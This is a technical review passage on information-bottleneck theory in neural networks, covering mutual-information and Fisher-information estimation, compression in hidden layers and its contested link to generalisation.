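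A noisy network also differs from the one it replaces, although small amounts of noise do little harm. On handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues counted an average of 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2 and 2,200 with β = 0.5. At the lower noise levels, the hidden layers resembled those of the noiseless network.

I(X;T_ℓ) did fall in some layers of the 2017 network when it was trained with tanh and β = 0.005. In the fifth layer it rose until epoch 28, while the activations spread out, and dropped from about epoch 80, when activations from the same class began to cluster. Adding a penalty to keep the weight matrices close to orthonormal kept most neurons away from the flat ends of tanh, which prevented the clustering and nearly all of the compression. A network without activation functions still compressed, because its activations formed clusters and later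 layers had fewer dimensions. A ReLU network showed almost no compression, because the positive activations kept spreading out even though many others gathered at zero.

In all these runs, the mutual information followed the clustering, and so did the entropy of the binned activations, with bins ten times as wide as β. This supports using binned entropy as an easy-to-compute measure of clustering, though not as a measure of mutual information.

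### Finite information through dropout

Many networks already contain a source of randomness. Dropout, a common method against overfitting, randomly sets some activations to zero during training. Ordinary dropout does not make the mutual information finite, because every unit may survive, in which case the layer reveals the input exactly. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023) showed that dropout with continuously distributed noise does make it finite. In the Gaussian version, the network multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1 and variance σ².

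Their proof covered ReLU networks. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, extended it to analytic activation functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. These include tanh, the sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The theorem assumes that the input has a bounded density and stays within a bounded region, and that the noise is limited in size and entropy.

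The difficult part of the proof concerns activations near zero. Multiplying a small activation by a random number changes it only slightly, so there is hardly any noise where f(x) is close to zero. The information could be infinite if the network produced such activations too often. The proof rules this out by showing that the average of log|f(X)| is finite. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a thin set of inputs, and near that set |f(x)| is at least a constant times some power of the distance to it. The logarithm goes to minus infinity there, but slowly enough for its average to remain finite. For example, if f(x) = x and X is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of ln X is −1.

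The data processing inequality implies that the information is also finite in every layer after the dropout, but the theorem does not guarantee this for the layers before it. Even a finite value can still be hard to estimate.

### Estimating the finite value

One option is to train a second network to estimate mutual information. The best-known method, MINE (mutual information neural estimation), searches for a scoring function that separates real pairs of inputs and activations from mismatched pairs. Better separation gives a higher lower bound on the mutual information. Geiger describes two studies that used MINE and reached different results. Elad and colleagues added Gaussian noise and saw no compression without a penalty on the weights. Jónsson and colleagues, who apparently added no noise, saw compression in the deep layers from the first epoch. The two studies also used different networks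 and images, but without noise, the mutual information that Jónsson and colleagues wanted to estimate was infinite anyway.

In 2026, Adilova and colleagues estimated mutual information in their dropout networks with a method called Difference of Entropies. It fits one distribution to the activations as a whole and another to the activations given the input, estimates an entropy from each, and subtracts the second from the first. They preferred it to MINE partly because MINE estimates a lower bound, and such bounds tend to level off when the true mutual information is large. But both entropy estimates are too high on average, so their difference can be too high or too low. The researchers also warn that the choice of estimator can strongly affect results in high dimensions.

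Their results complicate the link between compression and clustering. They compared about 500 trained models with eight architectures, some using Gaussian dropout and others adding noise whose size the network learned. They scored each model by dividing the spread within classes by the squared distance between class centres, so a lower score meant tighter clusters. Models with tighter clusters tended to have *more* information about the input. The rank correlation between information and the score was −0.46 for dropout and −0.75 for learned noise on the training data, although its sign reversed in some dropout settings.

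Goldfeld and colleagues followed individual networks through training with a constant amount of noise, so this does not refute their findings. A network that controls its own noise can lose information by adding more noise, without tightening its clusters. It can also form tight clusters and still keep the differences within them, if the noise is small enough. With dropout, the noise is proportional to the activations. A low I(X;T_ℓ) is therefore good evidence of clustering only if the noise has stayed constant.

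In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) dealt with high dimensions by compressing the data before estimating mutual information. They trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, with a little Gaussian dropout after each layer. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct the data from them, reduced each image from 784 pixels to four numbers. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, also reduced each layer to four numbers. They then estimated entropies from the distances between neighbouring points.

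Reducing the data to fewer dimensions does not change the mutual information if the data have only a few degrees of freedom and the reduction is invertible. The method did well on artificial images with known mutual information and two or four degrees of freedom. For real data, Butakov and colleagues proved that the reduction can lose any amount of information. For example, if one coordinate carries large, irrelevant noise and another carries the label in tiny variations, principal component analysis down to one dimension keeps the noise and discards the label. Handwritten digits have about 12 or 13 degrees of freedom by one estimate that the paper cites, so reducing them to four numbers probably loses some information. The information planes showed no clear large-scale compression phase, only several smaller rises and falls that differed between layers.

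### Rounded activations and the number of samples

Lorenzen and colleagues rounded the activations inside the network, which also makes the information finite because each layer then has a finite number of states. The result still depends on how coarse the rounding is. Their 32-bit networks lost almost no information between layers. With 4 bits, the amount of information differed clearly between layers, but the networks also fitted the data less well.

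Even a layer with a finite number of states can have far too many to count. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) studies networks in which each neuron in the measured layers outputs only 0 or 1. A layer with d neurons has k = 2^d possible patterns, and I(X;T_ℓ) equals the entropy of the patterns. The usual "plug-in" estimator counts how often each pattern occurs in N samples and puts the frequencies into the entropy formula.

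Twenty fair coins have an entropy of 20 bits and more than a million possible patterns. In 1,000 samples, almost every observed pattern will appear only once, with a frequency of 1/1,000, so the entropy estimated from these frequencies will be about log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits. Adding more coins raises the true entropy but not the estimate. In Nothnagel and Geiger's simulations with 1,000 samples, the estimates began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight coins.

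According to earlier theory, the number of samples N should be at least of the order of (k/log k)². About 800 samples, the size of the usual validation set for the 2017 task, are then enough for seven binary neurons, and the 10,000 test images of the standard digit collection are enough for about ten. In wider layers the estimate saturates at log₂ N, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 samples, and it can miss any change in the true value above that level.

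Nothnagel and Geiger name two earlier studies that do not meet this requirement. Raj, Nayak and Kalyani reported compression in binary networks with 20 neurons per layer, using 60,000 images. Each layer has about a million possible patterns, so the requirement is almost three billion images. In the study by Lorenzen and colleagues, eight neurons with 8 bits each have about 10¹⁹ possible states, which would require some 10³⁵ samples.

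The criticism affects some of Lorenzen and colleagues' results more than others. On the 2017 task, they used all 4,096 possible inputs, so their values are exact. On handwritten digits, their values are exact only for the 70,000 images in the collection. Under the rule, estimating the values for handwritten digits in general would take about 17 million images, even for their two-neuron layer.

A layer that uses only a few of its possible patterns needs fewer samples, as Nothnagel and Geiger acknowledge. But researchers do not know beforehand how many patterns a layer will use, and the earlier estimates started close to log N, which suggests saturation. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore trained 375 binary networks and tried to measure only layers narrow enough to estimate reliably, although a few of their layers for the 2017 task exceeded their own limit. Most of the networks ended training with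 at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak, though compression did not consistently go with better accuracy. In one network trained on digits, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, as if it had reduced the images to about one pattern per digit. These results show that compression occurs in binary networks even where the estimates are reliable.

In the examples of binary networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, the information was highest at the first epoch, whereas binned estimates in ordinary networks usually start low and rise. They suggest that this is because small random weights already produce varied patterns of zeros and ones in a binary network, but leave the activations of an ordinary network in only a few bins, as in Saxe and colleagues' one-unit model.

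### Estimates that break the data processing inequality

In a plain feedforward network, true mutual information cannot increase from one layer to the next, but estimates of it sometimes do. Geiger explains that this limit applies to the activations themselves, while the estimates are calculated from binned versions. Each layer receives the exact activations of the previous layer, not their bin numbers, so the bin numbers of successive layers do not form a Markov chain.

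The eight-input example shows how this can happen. With three bins, the early activations all fall into the middle bin, so the estimate is zero. If the next layer multiplies them by 50 and applies tanh, they move close to −1 or 1, and the estimate for that layer is one bit. The estimate rises even though the second layer has created no information, because a difference that was already there is now large enough to put the activations in different bins.

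Layer width can have a similar effect, because the binned entropy of a layer with d units and m bins cannot exceed d log m. Geiger cites an experiment by Schiemer and Ye with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units. The estimate of I(X;T_ℓ) was higher in the fourth layer than in the third throughout training because 12 units have many more possible states than two. Layer width can also produce a false decline with depth. In the 2017 network, the estimate for a layer of two units with 30 bins each could not exceed 9.8 of the 12 bits about the input, whatever the layer's weights.

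Estimates of information about the label can also violate the data processing inequality. When Lorenzen and colleagues used 30 bins on a ReLU network, their estimate of I(T_ℓ;Y) should have fallen steadily with depth but did not. Adding noise or rounding inside the network avoids a mismatch between the values the researcher measures and those later layers receive, but errors from too few samples can still cause violations.

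A network's accuracy provides another check on these estimates. If a network classifies ten equally common digits correctly 96.93% of the time, Fano's inequality implies that each of its layers has at least 3.0 bits of information about the label. In a published network with this accuracy, Geiger found that the estimate for the last layer was only about 1 bit.

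## Does a network generalise because it compresses?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought that compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit. This is right only if training reduces the information that layers keep about the input, networks that keep less do better on new data, and they do better because they keep less. There is fairly good evidence that some networks compress. The evidence that compressed networks generalise better is mixed, and several experiments count against compression as the general cause.

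### Does training compress the layers?

The most reliable measurements come from Nothnagel and Geiger, because their binary networks have few enough activation patterns to count. They ran 125 experiments three times each, on the 2017 task, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, and trained each network for 3,000 epochs. They defined a compression factor

ρ = (I_max − I_end) / I_max,

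where I_max is the highest value of I(X;T_ℓ) at any epoch and I_end is its average over the last 50 epochs. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 5 has ρ = 0.375. In a large majority of the experiments, ρ was at least 0.25. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, tended to raise it on the 2017 task and the colour photographs, but less clearly on the other two datasets.

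A positive ρ means only that the information ended below its peak, which does not establish a separate compression phase. The information may have been rising again by the end. In one network trained on clothing, the last hidden layer lost information and then regained it until it held nearly as much as the layer before it.

Layers of ordinary size have far too many patterns to count. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, instead measured how well a linear decoder can reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from that layer's output. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Excluding layers that process one pixel position at a time, the decoder recovered almost all the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last in seven of the nine networks.

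Much of that decline follows from the shape of the layers. Recoverability was lower where the input patches varied in many directions and the layer had few output channels to represent them. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's trained weights with random ones, and found that the effect varied across architectures. Some effects of training worked against each other. Giving random weights the directions in which the trained weights stretch their input raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models, while copying how much they stretch it tended to lower recoverability. A linear decoder can miss information that is present, so these results don't measure mutual information. But they give little reason to assume that training makes every large network discard more of its input.

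### Do compressed networks generalise better?

If compression helped, networks that retained less information would be more accurate, and the correlation between retained information and accuracy would be negative. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated rank correlations for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer, and found values from −0.76 to +0.86. Twelve were significantly positive and only four significantly negative. (Two of the positive ones came from layers slightly too wide for reliable estimates.)

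Their explanation is that a representation can shrink by losing irrelevant detail or by losing what the task requires, as when the toy network grouped cats with dogs. Some of the binary networks also had a layer of two neurons, which can produce only four patterns, so no later layer can tell ten kinds of clothing apart. Widening that layer raises both the information and the accuracy, which probably explains some of the strongest positive correlations.

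Weight decay can make the correlation between information and accuracy positive or negative. In one network trained on colour photographs, stronger weight decay steadily reduced the information, while accuracy first rose as overfitting decreased and then fell as the network began to underfit. The correlation therefore depends on which strengths of weight decay the experimenter includes. This does not explain the result from a network trained on digits, where stronger weight decay increased the information and reduced accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger left that result for future study.

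The roughly 500 models of Adilova and colleagues included much larger networks, trained on five datasets of images or news text. The networks that learned their own noise level trained on the objective

I(X;T|Y) + β × cross-entropy.

The first term is the superfluous information, meaning what T retains about the input beyond what it reveals about the label. Increasing β shifts the priority from compression to correct classification. In the networks with Gaussian dropout, the researchers kept the noise level constant within each setup and added a term to the loss that encouraged or discouraged clustering.

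With learned noise, networks that retained more information were also more accurate (rank correlation 0.74 on test data). The design partly explains this, because lowering β trades accuracy for compression. Still, the result shows that forcing a network to compress can reduce its accuracy. With dropout, information and accuracy were only weakly correlated (−0.17 on the training data).

Tighter clusters tended to go with more information about the input, as the previous section described, but the relation was non-linear, and its sign varied in the dropout experiments. The clustering score is lower for tighter clusters, and its correlation with information was −0.54 in a set of underfitting models, 0.27 in a set that fitted normally and 0.37 in an overfitting set. Adilova and colleagues suggest that how well a network generalises may influence both the information and the clustering. This is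 still a conjecture because the three sets did not all share the same architecture and dataset. The researchers also measured only converged models, so their results do not show whether the information fell during training.

### Networks that discard nothing

A network that cannot lose information in its hidden layers is a direct test of whether it needs to. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one for ImageNet. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

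new a = b, new b = a + F(b),

where F is a small convolutional network. (The full design also rearranges the values between some blocks, which loses nothing.) Suppose F squares its input and the halves are 3 and 5. The block outputs 5 and 3 + 25 = 28. To undo the step, we take the 5, square it, and subtract 25 from 28 to get back the 3. F itself need not be invertible, because the block passes b on unchanged.

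The network loses information only in the final step, when it averages over positions in the image, applies ReLU and reduces the result to scores for 1,000 classes. One version of the i-RevNet misclassified 24.7% of the validation images, the same as a standard residual network of similar depth, although it had 181 million parameters and the standard network had 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters misclassified 26.7%, compared with 25.2% for a similar, partly non-invertible network of about the same size. Invertibility may have reduced accuracy slightly at equal size, but a network can clearly classify photographs well without discarding information layer by layer.

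The activations of an i-RevNet nevertheless contract with depth, and the classes become easier to separate. Jacobsen and colleagues offer this as an alternative explanation for the success of deep networks. The contraction is a geometric form of compression, and measuring information by adding noise to the activations or binning them could make it look like lost information.

Shwartz-Ziv hypothesised in reply that invertible networks gradually separate the relevant parts of the input from the irrelevant ones, so that the final step can discard the irrelevant ones. This fits the i-RevNet results well, but it changes the original claim, because separating information without deleting it leaves I(X;T_ℓ) the same, and the information plane cannot show the separation.

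The i-RevNet generalises well without compressing in its hidden layers, and Saxe and colleagues found tanh networks that compressed but still overfitted. Together, these results suggest that hidden-layer compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

### Stopping before compression begins

The timing of compression is another problem for the claim. Practitioners often stop training when accuracy on validation data has not improved for a chosen number of steps, called the patience. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, marked these stopping points on the information planes of a small network that classified digits. With a patience of five iterations, training would have stopped before several layers began to compress, though a longer patience would have allowed some compression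 first.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also studied VGG16, a much larger convolutional network, on colour photographs. Several layers showed a clear compression phase on the training images, but only the output layer did on the test images. The network classified almost all the training images correctly and about 90% of the test images. They therefore suggested that compression might be linked to overfitting.

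This is weaker evidence than the binary networks provide. The estimator calculates an entropy from the similarities between activations in batches of 100 images, so it responds to clustering. The researchers also tuned how it measures distance so that images with the same label would look similar. The stopping points still show that validation accuracy can level off before this kind of clustering sets in.

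### Generalisation bounds

Theorists have tried to prove that compression limits the generalisation error, also called the generalisation gap. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and other colleagues conjectured that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((2^I(X;T_ℓ) + log(2/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. The argument treats the layers up to ℓ, together called the encoder, as if someone had chosen them without seeing the training data.

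A simple memoriser shows why this matters. Suppose there are two equally common classes and 10,000 training images. The encoder outputs the correct label for every training image and "class 0" for any other image. Its output is a single bit, so I(X;T) is at most 1, and the formula puts the gap below 0.02 with 95% confidence. Yet the memoriser makes no errors on the training images and misclassifies about half of new ones. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues published a counterexample of this kind in 2020.

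Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, added a term for how much the encoder depends on the training data. Their bound is roughly

gap ≲ √((I(X;T_ℓ|Y) + I(φ_ℓ;S) + 1) / n),

where φ_ℓ is the encoder and S is the training set. The memoriser has a small first term but a very large second one, because its encoder stores something about every training example. Deeper layers usually have less superfluous information but an encoder that depends more on the data, and the bound uses whichever layer gives the best total. It also replaces the exponential dependence on information with a linear one inside the square root.

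They tested these quantities on 540 residual networks trained on colour photographs. The smallest amount of superfluous information in any layer had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap in loss, and adding the encoder term raised this to 0.85. The combined measure had almost no advantage in rank correlation, at 0.86 compared with 0.85 for the superfluous information averaged over layers. They also trained 216 small networks while holding the estimated I(X;T_ℓ) roughly constant. In those networks, even the combined measure had a correlation of only 0.41 with the gap.

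The 540 networks are the best evidence that compression and generalisation go together, but they conflict with the binary networks less than they seem to. Kawaguchi and colleagues correlated information with the generalisation gap, while Nothnagel and Geiger used accuracy. A network that guesses at random on both training and test data has no gap, so losing useful information can shrink the gap while ruining accuracy. The 540 networks were also deterministic, and the researchers added noise to their activations only to measure information, so the estimates partly reflect clustering.

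*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) reports unresolved concerns about the proof, specifically about how the bound's supposedly constant terms behave as n grows. It argues that the bound depends on the entropies H(T|Y) and H(φ) rather than on the two mutual informations. For a deterministic encoder, replacing I(X;T|Y) with H(T|Y) changes nothing, because the two are equal. Replacing the other mutual information with H(φ) can matter a great deal, because H(φ) also includes randomness in training that is unrelated to the data.

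*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) derives other bounds that include the information lost in irreversible layers. But even a correct bound of this type would not show that compression causes generalisation, since a network can generalise well when its bound is large. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the information is "not the only or necessary way" to control the generalisation gap.

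### Neural collapse and grokking

Late in training, the last hidden layer often maps all the training examples of a class to nearly the same point, with the class centres spread evenly apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. In a separate phenomenon called grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data, then improves sharply on new data after much more training.

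Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, trace both late compression and grokking to the contraction of classes. Let V be the average squared distance between an activation vector and its class centre, after dividing all activations by the length of the longest possible one. If we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on that scale, then

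I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / 2σ² nats.

With σ = 0.1, reducing V from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 5 nats to 0.5. Sakamoto and Sato also prove an upper bound on the test error that falls as V falls, as long as the class centres lie on the correct side of the classifier's boundaries.

Their theory also explains the delay. For learning rate η and weight decay λ, the number of steps needed to fit the training data scales as 1/η, while the number needed for the classes to collapse scales as 1/(λη). With λ = 0.01, the second time scale is about a hundred times as long. The theorem applies to gradient descent on the squared error, with a smooth activation function and some conditions on the network's shape and starting weights.

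In experiments on handwritten digits, Sakamoto and Sato started a small ReLU network with weights eight times their usual size, which makes grokking more likely. Long after the network had fitted the training data, the variance within classes in the training set fell as test accuracy rose, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. The estimated superfluous information also fell. Some of the estimates were negative, which the true quantity cannot be, but a second measure of dependence followed the same pattern. On this account, lower variance within classes produces both compression and generalisation, and compression does not cause generalisation.

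Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested whether a network must cluster each class tightly to generalise. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, a standard case of grokking. Clustering began while the network was still memorising, before it did well on new examples. They also trained networks on colour photographs with a penalty that prevented tight clusters, and these networks generalised as well as those trained without it.

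Flatness followed generalisation more closely. A solution is flat when small changes to the weights change the training loss only a little. In the transformer, flatness appeared only when the network began to generalise. When Han and colleagues pushed networks away from flat solutions, generalisation came later, even on tasks that do not normally show grokking. They also proved that neural collapse leads to flatness under standard assumptions, so collapse may be one of several routes to generalisation. The experiment shows that generalisation does not require tight clusters, but it is weaker evidence about information loss because they did not measure mutual information.

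### Description length along the training path

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for compression in the weights instead of the activations. They start from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data.

They avoid encoding millions of weights by measuring how many bits it takes to send the training labels to someone who already has the images and knows the training procedure. The sender divides the training set into blocks. For each new block, both sides use a network trained on the earlier blocks to predict the labels, and sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave that label. The receiver can then train on the new labels too, and ends up with the same final network. The *prequential regret* is the total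 number of bits sent minus the number the same labels would have taken using the final network's predictions.

In a dataset of 1,000 images from ten equally common classes, encoding the labels for a first block of 100 takes 100 × log₂ 10, or 332 bits, because no network has been trained yet. If the network then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take 137 bits, bringing the total to 469. A network that only memorises must guess every new label, so it needs 3,322 bits in total. If both final networks fit the training labels perfectly, these totals are also their regrets.

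The encoder term I(φ_ℓ;S) provides the link to the information bottleneck, and it cannot exceed the average length of a code for the weights. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights under one particular code. Their proof requires a condition that nobody can check directly and that fails when a network underfits or memorises strongly.

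In 540 networks trained on the same colour photographs that Kawaguchi and colleagues used, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with both the gap in loss and the gap in classification error. Kawaguchi and colleagues' best combined measure had reached 0.85 for loss and 0.76 for classification error. The correlations were similarly strong across 99 networks trained on a harder dataset with 100 classes. Three of those 99 networks underfitted severely and had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length.

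The high correlation is less surprising than it looks, because each block is scored by the network's loss on images it has not yet trained on. The regret is therefore close to a direct measurement of generalisation with smaller training sets. It is useful because it needs no separate test set, but its correlation with generalisation does not show that a short description causes a network to generalise.

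The accompanying guarantee for deterministic training doesn't settle the matter either, because in its published form it cannot rule out any level of test error, even 100%. Suppose a network gets all m training examples right and all n test examples wrong. If we split the m + n examples at random, the probability that exactly those n land in the test set is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. The guarantee rules out only outcomes less likely than a threshold, which is this probability multiplied by further factors below 1. The worst case is more likely than the threshold, so the guarantee allows it however small the regret.

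We also can't infer much about what the activations retain from the fact that the weights have a short description. For example, a layer that copies its input takes almost no bits to describe and loses no information.

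## Measuring Fisher information in a hidden layer

Fisher information can stay finite in a deterministic network, where mutual information with a continuous input is usually infinite. It measures how precisely a parameter θ of the data can be estimated, and noise limits that precision even in the raw data. For example, a single pixel with mean θ and variance 1 has F = 1 both before and after tanh.

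By the data processing inequality, if the Fisher information F is finite in the data, it is finite in every layer, even if the network adds no noise. The data must be noisy, however, because a pixel with noise variance v has F = 1/v, which grows without limit as v approaches zero.

F is hard to calculate in a hidden layer because its definition requires the probability density of the activations, which is unknown. Estimating that density from samples is infeasible for a layer with hundreds of neurons, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If a layer has more neurons than its input has dimensions, the activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no ordinary density. Weimar and colleagues therefore start from a simpler quantity that requires only averages and covariances.

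### Linear Fisher information

Let μ(θ) be the vector of a layer's average activations when the parameter is θ. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies around its average and how the neurons vary together. Linear Fisher information is

J(θ) = (∂μ/∂θ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (∂μ/∂θ).

For a single neuron, J is the squared slope of the average activation with respect to θ, divided by the variance. J is large when a small change in θ changes the average by a lot compared with the noise.

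The formula comes from a search for the best linear estimator. Suppose we already know that θ is close to some value θ₀ and want to refine the guess with a weighted sum of activations:

θ̂ = θ₀ + wᵀ(T − μ(θ₀)).

Near θ₀, this guess is unbiased if wᵀ(∂μ/∂θ) = 1, and its variance is wᵀΣw. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli et al., 2015) shows that the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(∂μ/∂θ) and that the smallest possible variance is 1/J. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below 1/F, so J cannot exceed F.

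Stein and colleagues prove the same inequality using the fact that the covariance between the activations and the score equals ∂μ/∂θ. Their argument also gives the size of the gap. F is the variance of the score, and J is the variance of the best approximation to the score that is linear in the activations, so F − J is the variance of the approximation's error.

J equals F exactly when the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. This is true of a Gaussian whose mean depends on θ but whose covariance does not, and of a Poisson count with an unknown rate. It is also true of any variable with only two values, because a straight line can pass through any two points. This is why Stein and colleagues found that J matched F at every θ for the sign of a noisy pixel.

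When the covariance of a Gaussian also depends on θ, F has a second term, which *Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System* (2013) gives as

F = J + ½ tr[((∂Σ/∂θ)Σ⁻¹)²],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. J leaves out everything that θ does to the spread of the data.

### Two examples

A ReLU unit that receives a Gaussian pixel with variance 1 and mean θ = 0 retains F ≈ 0.82, as the first section showed. The exact value is 1/2 + 1/π. When the pixel is positive, the score is the pixel's value, and these cases contribute 1/2 to the average squared score. When the pixel is negative, the unit outputs zero, whose score is the average negative pixel value, −√(2/π) or about −0.80, and these cases contribute 1/π.

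J is the squared slope of the average output divided by the output's variance. The slope is 1/2 because only positive pixels respond to a small change in θ, and the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. Hence J ≈ 0.25/0.341 ≈ 0.73.

A linear estimator therefore extracts about 90% of the information in the ReLU's output. It misses the rest because the score jumps from 0 to −0.80 when the output reaches zero, and a linear function cannot reproduce that jump. If we add a second number that is 1 when the output is zero and 0 otherwise, the score can be written as a weighted sum of the two numbers, and J rises to 0.82.

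J can also be zero when F is not. Suppose x is Gaussian with mean zero, and the unknown parameter is its standard deviation σ. The average of x is zero whatever σ is, so J = 0. But x is still informative, since large values of either sign suggest a large σ. At σ = 1 the score is x² − 1, which has variance 2, so F = 2. If we give the linear estimator x² instead of x, the average is σ², which has slope 2 at σ = 1, and the variance there is also 2. Then J = 2²/2 = 2, which equals F.

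Squaring lets a linear estimator extract information that was already there. J can therefore rise from one layer to the next, unlike F. A plot of J against depth could seem to show a gain in information when the network has only rearranged it, so testing whether a network conserves Fisher information requires an estimate closer to F.

### Where the measure comes from

Neuroscientists developed many of these methods to study how accurately groups of neurons represent a stimulus. In a typical experiment, θ is the angle of a striped pattern, T is the list of spike counts from the recorded neurons, and a neuron's tuning curve is its average spike count as a function of θ. J measures how well a linear decoder could distinguish two slightly different angles.

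Kanitscheider and colleagues use the visual system to explain the restriction to linear decoders. Neurons in the primary visual cortex carry substantial linear information about orientation because their average responses vary with orientation. They also carry information about faces, but extracting it takes sophisticated nonlinear processing, so J for faces should be low there and higher in later visual areas.

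The covariance matrix has been at the centre of this research since the question arose of whether more neurons always mean more precision. If each neuron's noise were independent, J would be a sum over neurons and would grow with their number. Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues showed in 2014 that one kind of shared noise prevents this. According to *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, they considered noise that moves the whole population in the direction ∂μ/∂θ, exactly as a change in the stimulus would. If this noise has strength ε and the population would otherwise have information J₀, then

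J = J₀/(1 + εJ₀),

which stays below 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, increasing J₀ from 100 to 10,000 raises J only from 50 to 99.

In a deterministic network, all the noise in the layers comes from the input, so a thousand hidden neurons that receive the same noisy pixel cannot average its noise away. The correlations that limit the Fisher information J can be very small, though, and small errors in estimating them can produce large errors in J.

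Kanitscheider and colleagues tested a correction for such errors on 52 recording units in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque, which was shown each of two orientations 900 times. For the least noisy images and the smaller difference in angle, 100 trials per orientation were enough to bring the corrected estimate within 10% of its final value. When they instead trained a decoder and scored it on held-out trials, the training and validation estimates were still far apart after all 900 trials per orientation. Neuroscientists still use the correction, and *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) adapts it to unequal numbers of trials.

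### Raising J towards F

In the examples, we could choose a helpful extra feature because we knew the distribution. *Pearson information-based lower bound on Fisher information* (Zachariah and Stoica, 2016) generalizes this idea by deriving a lower bound on F from chosen moments of the data, and *A Pessimistic Approximation for the Fisher Information Measure* (2015) does so by using the skewness and kurtosis to tighten J. In a hidden layer, nobody knows which features will help, so Weimar and colleagues generate many at random.

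Their algorithm multiplies the d activations of a layer by a random matrix with d′ rows, each entry drawn from a standard Gaussian. This produces d′ weighted sums. It applies a leaky ReLU to each sum, with a factor of 0.7 for negative values, adds a little independent Gaussian noise, and calculates J for the resulting d′ numbers. The researchers repeat the procedure with larger and larger d′, and take the level at which J stops growing as their estimate of F.

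The leaky ReLU is invertible, and so is the random matrix on the space of activations if d′ is at least d, so together they lose no information. The bend in the leaky ReLU gives the linear estimator new, nonlinear features. The added noise removes a small amount of information, but it prevents Σ from becoming nearly singular when many features overlap. Since the transformation cannot increase F, the true J of the transformed data remains a lower bound on the layer's F.

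The result is equivalent to training only the final linear layer of a small auxiliary network whose first-layer weights are random. If Weimar and colleagues had trained all the weights to maximise J, gradient descent might have stopped at a poor local optimum. The auxiliary network also has an easier task than the network under study, because it only has to distinguish values of θ very close to one reference value rather than work over the whole range.

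For their main experiments, they increased d′ by 30 at a time and stopped when the last three values of J varied less than a tenth as much as the first three. If J rose by less than 5% over the first three rounds, they assumed it was already close to F and averaged its values from those rounds. In most layers, J needed little correction.

A harder test used 50 independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, and the task was to estimate their common standard deviation at σ = 1. Each number contributes F = 2, so the true total is 100, while J starts at zero. Weimar and colleagues used a sample size of 100,000, compared σ = 0.95 with σ = 1.05, and increased d′ by 100 at a time. The estimate climbed from zero towards 100. (One sentence of the paper says that the parameter is the mean, but F would then be 50.)

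In the earlier example with a single x, every random feature is a weighted sum of x and its absolute value |x|, because the published transformation adds no constant before the leaky ReLU. The average of |x| depends on σ, and using it gives J ≈ 1.75, compared with a true F of 2. Adding more features cannot raise J further, so the curve levels off at 88% of the true value. A plateau therefore does not prove that J has reached F. In 50 dimensions the missing constant hardly matters, because many features together can approximate the length of the vector, for which J is about 99.5.

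### Bias and random error

With finite samples, the estimate of J is too high on average. Suppose we have N samples at each of two parameter values a distance δ apart. Let Δμ be the difference between the two sample means and S the average of the two sample covariance matrices. For d neurons with Gaussian noise, Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the unbiased estimate

Ĵ = [(2N − d − 3)/(2N − 2)] · (ΔμᵀS⁻¹Δμ)/δ² − 2d/(Nδ²).

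The subtracted term corrects for noise in the two means. Even if θ had no effect on a layer, its two sample means would differ slightly by chance. Squaring makes these differences positive, so they add 2/(Nδ²) per neuron. The inverse of a sample covariance matrix is too large on average, and the factor in square brackets corrects for this. Weimar and colleagues leave this factor out because their samples are large enough to make it almost exactly 1.

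The bias grows with the number of dimensions, so the embedding algorithm needs a correction to work. Without it, the estimate would keep rising with d′ even after new features stopped adding information.

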